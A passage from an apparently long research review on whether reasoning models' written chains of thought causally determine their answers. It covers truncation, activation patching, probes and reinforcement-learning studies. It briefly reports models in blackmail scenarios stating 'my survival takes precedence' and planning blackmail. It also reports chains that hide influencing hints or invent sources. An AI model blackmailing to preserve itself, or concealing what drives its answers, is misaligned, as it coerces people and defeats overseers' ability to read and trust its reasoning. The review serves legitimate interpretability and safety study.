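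The smaller model depended less on its steps, especially in long problems. Its patching rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of hops.

On matched cases for Qwen3-4B, text editing changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. The gap was widest on two-hop problems, at 20.2 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on stated steps, perhaps because the model rereads a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

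But patching may also understate it. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the text and in the layers below, so later passes can still use it. Even patching the fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers, fewer than editing the step's text did, so part of the gap may come from the limits of patching. Editing the text also fits the definition of causal dependence more closely, because it changes the step that later passes receive.

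Either way, the answer usually followed the step's content in Qwen3-4B, which is strong evidence that the model used the step. The evidence covers only synthetic lookups and two small models from one family. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, and the prompts told them to state each intermediate name. Real problems seldom divide into steps as neatly as these lookups do.

### Rubrics, fact checks and program traces

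In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more natural tasks. Twelve models graded chemistry answers with a rubric, checked claims through a list of yes-or-no questions, verified statements about tables with a query, or traced the variables in a short program. In each task, a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate work. For example, if one rubric item changes from true to false, only one total score is correct.

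The researchers first checked whether each model's answer matched its intermediate work, then edited that work and checked whether the model's new answer matched the edited version. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched both times was, on average, 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched the first time. A match between the answer and the written work is therefore poor evidence that the model used that work.

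The largest model, Qwen3-235B, behaved very differently across tasks. Its chemistry grades matched the rubric 83% of the time before and after the edits. Its predictions of program output matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. Grading is hard without the rubric, whereas a capable model can work out a program's output directly from the code.

Somov and colleagues also let eight of the models pass the intermediate work to a tool that applied the rule. The gap mostly fell below 3 points, which they take as evidence that much of the original failure came from difficulty applying the rule. For program traces, they conclude instead that the models had been bypassing the trace. Copying a list into a tool call is easier than working out the answer from it, so the tool result shows that models can read and copy edited work, but not that they use it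 when they answer without a tool.

A model that rejects an edited trace may be behaving sensibly, because the trace now contradicts the program. But telling models to prioritize the edited trace made little consistent difference. The researchers also turned off the Qwen models' long chains of thought, so the findings may not apply to reasoning models.

These results help explain why larger models sometimes depend more on written steps than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the larger of their two models depended more on written steps. A larger model is better at applying a written result, but also better at finding the answer without it. Which ability matters more depends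 on the task.

### Why dependence is not faithfulness

An answer can depend on written steps even when those steps omit an important part of how the model reached the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

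The more sentences were copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied text therefore influenced the answer, even though it did not mention the hint. The hint had affected many small choices in the text, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that most chains written after such a cue contain no single step that durably changes the chance of an outcome by 0.1 or more. This is compatible with the finding of Macar and colleagues, since many smaller changes can add up. But the model could also be taking the answer straight from the cue, so the two studies do not settle how often a cue affects the answer through the text.

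Showing that an answer depends on a step also does not establish that the step describes the computation behind it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) found that models work out intermediate results in arithmetic while writing the chain, and concluded that the chain faithfully reflects their internal computation. That evidence supports the chain's account of when and in what order the model computes the results, but a model can still misdescribe how it got each one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition.

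A stated reason can also have almost no effect. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues found that removing this idea from the whole chain barely changed the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Survival was therefore probably not the models' motive, even though they stated it as one.

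Conversely, a written chain can accurately describe how a model found its answer without causing that answer. Suppose a model finds Borin, Cass and Dunn in that order while reading the prompt, and then writes the three names. The chain is accurate, but changing Cass to Esk in the text would not change the answer. A test that inserts errors would correctly find that the answer does not depend on the text. Lanham and colleagues likewise write that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

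## What reinforcement-trained reasoning models do with their written steps

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards every line of a successful attempt, including lines that contributed nothing to the answer. It could therefore produce a model that depends on its written steps, one that doesn't use them, or one that uses them only some of the time. Many tests of whether a model's answer causally depends on its written steps used small models or models without this training. Others, mostly from 2026, tested reasoning models, including the full-size R1.

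### When the answer becomes fixed

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. The second cut the chain short and forced the model to choose an option immediately. The third gave the unfinished text to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the option the first model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one. If the first two methods give the right answer long before the third does, the first model has settled on an answer that its text does not yet reveal.

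They tested R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion. The questions were multiple-choice and came from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. For each method, the researchers measured how fast accuracy rose over the course of the chain, then calculated the difference between the rates:

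| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, R1's probe and forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain and had little room to improve. The reader caught up as the text began to favour an option. On the science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose at almost the same rate for all three methods. The figures are differences between these rates, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 42 percentage points more accurate than the reader.

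The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure for science questions is still about half its figure for recall. Part of the reason may be that the researchers trained the probes on recall questions and then applied them unchanged to science, where the GPT-OSS probe was right only 51% of the time, compared with 68% for R1. But a poor probe can't be the whole explanation, because the forced answers, which don't involve a probe, gave a similar result.

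Two of R1's answers to recall questions illustrate the difference. The first question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before the chain began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second question was about the output of a line of Python code. R1 at first favoured the correct answer for Python 2. At step 38 it considered Python 3, noted that the output would differ and switched answers, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

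Boppana and colleagues call text like the first example performative. The word suggests an audience, but the evidence does not require one, since a person who is sure of an answer may still check the other options. The experiment does show that R1 could often have given the same answer without most of the chain. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. So even where the chain helped R1 reach its answer, much of it came after the answer was available.

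A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to tell correct chains from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it scored the correct chain higher 95% of the time (85% for R1), while a classifier that used only the text did so 59% of the time. The models still rated their confidence in the incorrect chains at 4.55 out of 5. The researchers could not use the hidden signal to correct the errors, and concluded that it was "diagnostic, not causal". Forced answers are stronger evidence that a model has settled on an answer early, because the model itself produces them.

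### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena and colleagues looked for the exact sentence at which a chain settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, *p*ᵢ. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

*i*\* = the value of *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 in three lines, with these invented values:

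| Text kept | Confidence in 1,692 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | – |
| 47 × 6 = 282 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The line above, and 47 × 30 = 1410 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Both lines above, and 282 + 1410 = 1692 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The boundary is the second line because the model can then add the two products in a single pass. But the first line contributes just as much, since the sum needs both products. The third line comes after the boundary, even though the model may copy its answer from there in an ordinary run. The boundary therefore marks where the model could answer if forced to, but doesn't show which lines it uses.

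The boundary is defined by the largest rise in confidence, so every chain has one. The finding is how abrupt that rise is. In the chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Afterwards, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level without a chain and its level with the full chain.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Across benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles and science, Gemma 4 26B usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often committed to a wrong answer and later revised it. On the competition problems, gpt-oss-20b chains with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same wrong guesses,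 so the guesses seem to reflect the problem and not just chance.

To test the two parts of the chain, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction and forced an answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

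| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The large difference is good evidence that the answer depends on the content of the earlier text, since changing a few digits barely changes the chain's length. It is weaker evidence that the later text does nothing. The model could still use the intact earlier numbers when the later ones were changed, but it had only the question to work from when the earlier ones were changed. A more even comparison would change the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place. Changing half of the later numbers also altered 28% of the answers, so the model was not ignoring them. The test covered only gpt-oss-20b on 2025 AIME problems.

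### Whether the rest of the chain is idle

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a word philosophers use for something that has causes but no effects. This description is stronger than their evidence supports, partly because they kept only chains for problems that the model got wrong without a chain, and only if the chain raised its confidence by at least 0.5. The results therefore show how useful chains divide into parts, but not how often an entire chain is unnecessary, as R1's may have been on the question about the New World Order.

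This selection may also explain a disagreement between the two studies. Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty made the biggest difference, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model's family mattered more. The second study excluded problems that a model could solve without a chain of thought, which removed most of the easy cases that produced the contrast in the first.

Truncation tests can also miss the role of a model's checks. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 and tests whether the digits of its answer add up to a multiple of 9. If it has reached 1,692, the answer passes and the model keeps it. Had it reached 1,682, the same check could have led it to the right answer. Cutting the successful chain just before the check leaves the answer unchanged, so the check appears to have no effect, even though the final answer depended on its result.

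Such checks rarely change the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. They compared each possible answer stated in a chain with the next one. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these comparisons, and in most models it went from wrong to right in fewer than 2%. The text after the first answer accounted for 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checks would presumably be more useful.

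That gain is small for so much text. Kang and colleagues also found a benefit in training, which tests on finished chains could not detect. They trained two ordinary models on R1-style chains cut off after the first, second or later statement of the answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on chains with six statements scored about 4 points higher than those trained on chains with one. Nearly all of the improvement came from getting the first answer right, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Text that does nothing for the answer it follows may therefore still be useful as training material. Scalena and colleagues themselves mention a possible role in training and warn against concluding that the later text is useless.

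The wording of a chain is a poor guide to whether the model is still deciding. In R1's answers to recall questions, Boppana and colleagues found about half as many reversals and second thoughts per step when the probe was confident throughout (0.020) as when it was not (0.045), so expressions of doubt carry some information about the response as a whole. But whether the probe's confidence shifted near these expressions varied with the model, the benchmark and the size of the window. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

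Jia and Mu repeated their Gemma experiment with inserted errors on Llama 3.1 8B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's output. On hard reasoning tasks, Llama followed the inserted error to a wrong answer in 65.5% of cases, and the R1 imitator did so in only 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to a habit of self-checking that the imitator acquired through reinforcement learning. However, Kang and colleagues list this model among those that learned by imitation, so it would have picked up any such habit from R1's output. Jia and Mu also inserted the errors into the worked solution that follows the long chain of thought, not the chain itself. An intact chain could help a model recover, much as R1 used its worked solution to give correct sums when Fu and colleagues replaced its long chain with random content.

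### Whether training makes the steps matter

These experiments examine finished models, so they can't tell us whether reinforcement learning increased or reduced the models' dependence on their steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence before and after training. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares the probability of the model's answer after the first *k* tokens of the chain, *p*ₖ, with its probability after all *T* tokens:

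CIR = (1 ÷ *T*) × the sum over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 until halfway through the chain and 0.9 from then on. Each cut in the first half scores 0.53 and each cut in the second half scores 0, so CIR is about 0.27. If the same jump came a fifth of the way through, CIR would be about 0.11. A low score therefore means the answer was available early. Like other truncation measures, CIR does not separate the effect of what the tokens state from the effect of having more of them.

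A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain alone gives a reader enough to reach the answer. Another language model reads the chain with the answer deleted and tries to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A chain can score high on one measure and low on the other. If the model had the answer before it began but then wrote a clear solution, the chain has low causal importance and high sufficiency. A chain that the model needed but wrote in a private code has high causal importance and low sufficiency.

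Yu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, which had not had this kind of training. They trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. The reward depended only on the answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1.

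Some chains of thought became almost empty during training. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid, the model learned to write a general plan without working out the intermediate grids. On futoshiki, a logic puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase it had copied from the instructions.

To check that the model did not need such chains, the researchers repeated the training with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote a chain finished about 5 percentage points below the one that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure was high, it finished 18 points above. The tasks with low scores were evidently ones the model could learn without writing anything. This comparison is more convincing than the truncation scores alone, because the direct model had no chain to cut.

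Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Over all 40 tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. If the model already used its chain on a task before reinforcement training, it tended to keep doing so afterward. This makes sense because an outcome-based reward can only strengthen chains that the model already sometimes writes.

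These results are a poor basis for conclusions about R1. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each learned a single task, and chains were limited to 1,024 tokens. Many of the tasks could be solved without a chain. Yu and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, which is closer to the problems companies use to train reasoning models. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, although the training rewarded only the answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore make steps matter more when a model needs them to earn the reward.

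### Two ways to increase dependence

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for chains that had become idle. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero and collected step-by-step solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the small model to imitate the steps but not the answers. A few dozen examples made a large difference:

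| Example solutions | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. So the model could improve somewhat by using shortcuts, but it improved much more once it had a method it could write out. R1 also learned from written examples before its main reinforcement learning, which is another reason not to assume that its chains developed as the small model's did.

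The other remedy was to add the causal importance or the sufficiency of each chain to the reward. This raised both measures, even when only one was rewarded, and left accuracy about the same. A model could in principle earn the causal reward just by delaying its answer. If no option became likely until the last line, cutting the chain short at any point would change the prediction, even if the earlier lines contributed nothing. Yu and colleagues found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the chains after this training, so delay was probably not the only change. *CRoS* (October 2026) bases a causal reward on scrambled chains and reports that it improves both accuracy and faithfulness. This kind of reward should be harder to earn by delay, because scrambling doesn't change a chain's length.

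*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tested a related kind of training, meant to make the method a model describes in its text match the one that probes detect in the network. The researchers altered the partial products that models wrote in two-digit multiplications, such as the 282 and 1,410 in 47 × 36. On problems where the probes indicated that a model had changed its method, altering these numbers affected the result 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. The models had apparently moved from recalling the product to calculating it from the written parts. The effect was smaller over the full set of problems, and questions that required combining two facts showed no comparable change.

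### Hints that the chain leaves out

The best-known criticism of reasoning models' chains is that they omit things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. More reinforcement learning raised this rate at first, but it levelled off well below 100%.

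Later work disputes how much follows from this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful, because a network's computation can't always be described neatly as a series of steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study used one kind of hint on one benchmark. A comment on the forum page for Chen and colleagues' paper argues that the hints were so simple that a model could use them within a forward pass, without writing anything about them.

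*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea with clues, some of which took work to understand. It used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Each prompt included one of 131 clues. Some gave the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a riddle, such as a note that the answer was 4,002 more than the number of characters in a phrase.

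METR first measured how well each model could solve each clue without a chain of thought. The models were at least 99% sure of the answer for three clues from Anthropic's earlier evaluations, but gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less for some others. METR then examined 21,272 responses that used these harder clues and found only three in which the model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it.

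This supports the view that the reasoning takes place across the trajectory. A model needs the tokens if it almost never solves a clue without writing but solves it at least 95% of the time when it can write. The steps it needed also nearly always appeared in readable form, so the models were not using the extra tokens merely as filler. However, the researchers did not alter individual steps, so the result does not show which ones the answers depended on. They also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have made the models more open about the clues.

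The finding also depends on what counts as disclosure. The models did not reliably admit to using a clue, even a complex one, so METR counted a chain as faithful in a relaxed sense if it showed every major step of the reasoning, regardless of whether the model disclosed where the information came from. In an invented example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model attributes the instruction to a dream, but its chain would count as faithful because it shows both steps, multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16 and later adding 7 to get 23.

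The chain falsely says that the numbers came from a dream, so it is a bad explanation of why the model answered 23. But the model may still have used the written product, 16, to calculate its answer. If changing the 16 to 18 would make the model answer 25, the written product is part of the calculation. Readers can learn less from a chain that omits or invents a source, but this doesn't show that its steps have no effect on the answer. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the hint worked partly through text that never mentioned it.

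### Two kinds of difficulty

Boppana and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and METR all found that chains of thought matter more when tasks are harder for the model. A task can be hard because it requires a long series of dependent operations or because it requires a fact that the model is unsure of. Only the first kind of difficulty gives a model a computational reason to write out steps.

Jia and Mu inserted errors into Gemma's chains and compared the effects across school and university subjects, using the same multiple-choice format throughout. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts, a subject that mainly tests recall. It probably followed the errors in global facts because it had little knowledge to contradict them, not because it was using the chain to carry out a calculation.

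A model that often follows errors in its written steps may be relying on those steps, or it may just be uncertain. Tasks with a known structure better distinguish the two. When He and colleagues gave open reasoning models long lists of rearrangements, accuracy fell to chance without the chain, and factual knowledge could not have helped. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ruled out prior knowledge by using invented names in their lookups. Qwen3-4B depended on its steps about as much with two of these lookups as with six, so length alone did not increase its dependence.

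The best explanation for these results is whether the model can reach the answer without the chain, not how difficult a person would find the question. The same question can therefore require a chain from one model but not from another, and a chain's role can change as models improve. Boppana and colleagues ran the recall questions on smaller models trained on R1's output. At the start of the chain, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter version did little better than chance, while the probe for the full-size R1 was already accurate.

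### The limits of open-weight evidence

Nearly all the causal evidence comes from models with downloadable weights. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' raw chains, so only those companies could run these tests on the strongest commercial models. METR studied two Claude models by varying the clues and reading the chains, but it didn't change anything inside the network.

The most detailed tests on open models have used the smallest ones. Boppana and colleagues applied probes and forced answers to the 671-billion-parameter R1, but Scalena and colleagues ran their corruption test on a 20-billion-parameter model, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran their patching experiments on models with at most 4 billion. No study has edited individual steps in a model of R1's size to test whether the answer changes to a specific predicted one.

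It is unclear whether the stronger commercial models would need their chains more or less. They know more and can do more in one pass, which should make their chains less necessary on any fixed set of questions. But people also give them much longer tasks, which no model could complete in a single pass. Differences in training may matter too. Two models with the same outcome-based reward could develop different habits if only one began with written examples, as happened with Yu and colleagues' small models.

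The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks. Almost all end in one short answer, such as a number or the letter of an option, which makes it easy to tell whether a change to the chain affected the answer. Reasoning models now also work as agents that write, run and revise code over many hours. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents on this kind of work, and they point out that a commitment boundary may not exist when a task has no single final answer. If an agent edits twenty files, researchers would first have to decide which edits count as the outcome, then trace each of those edits to the written steps it depended on.
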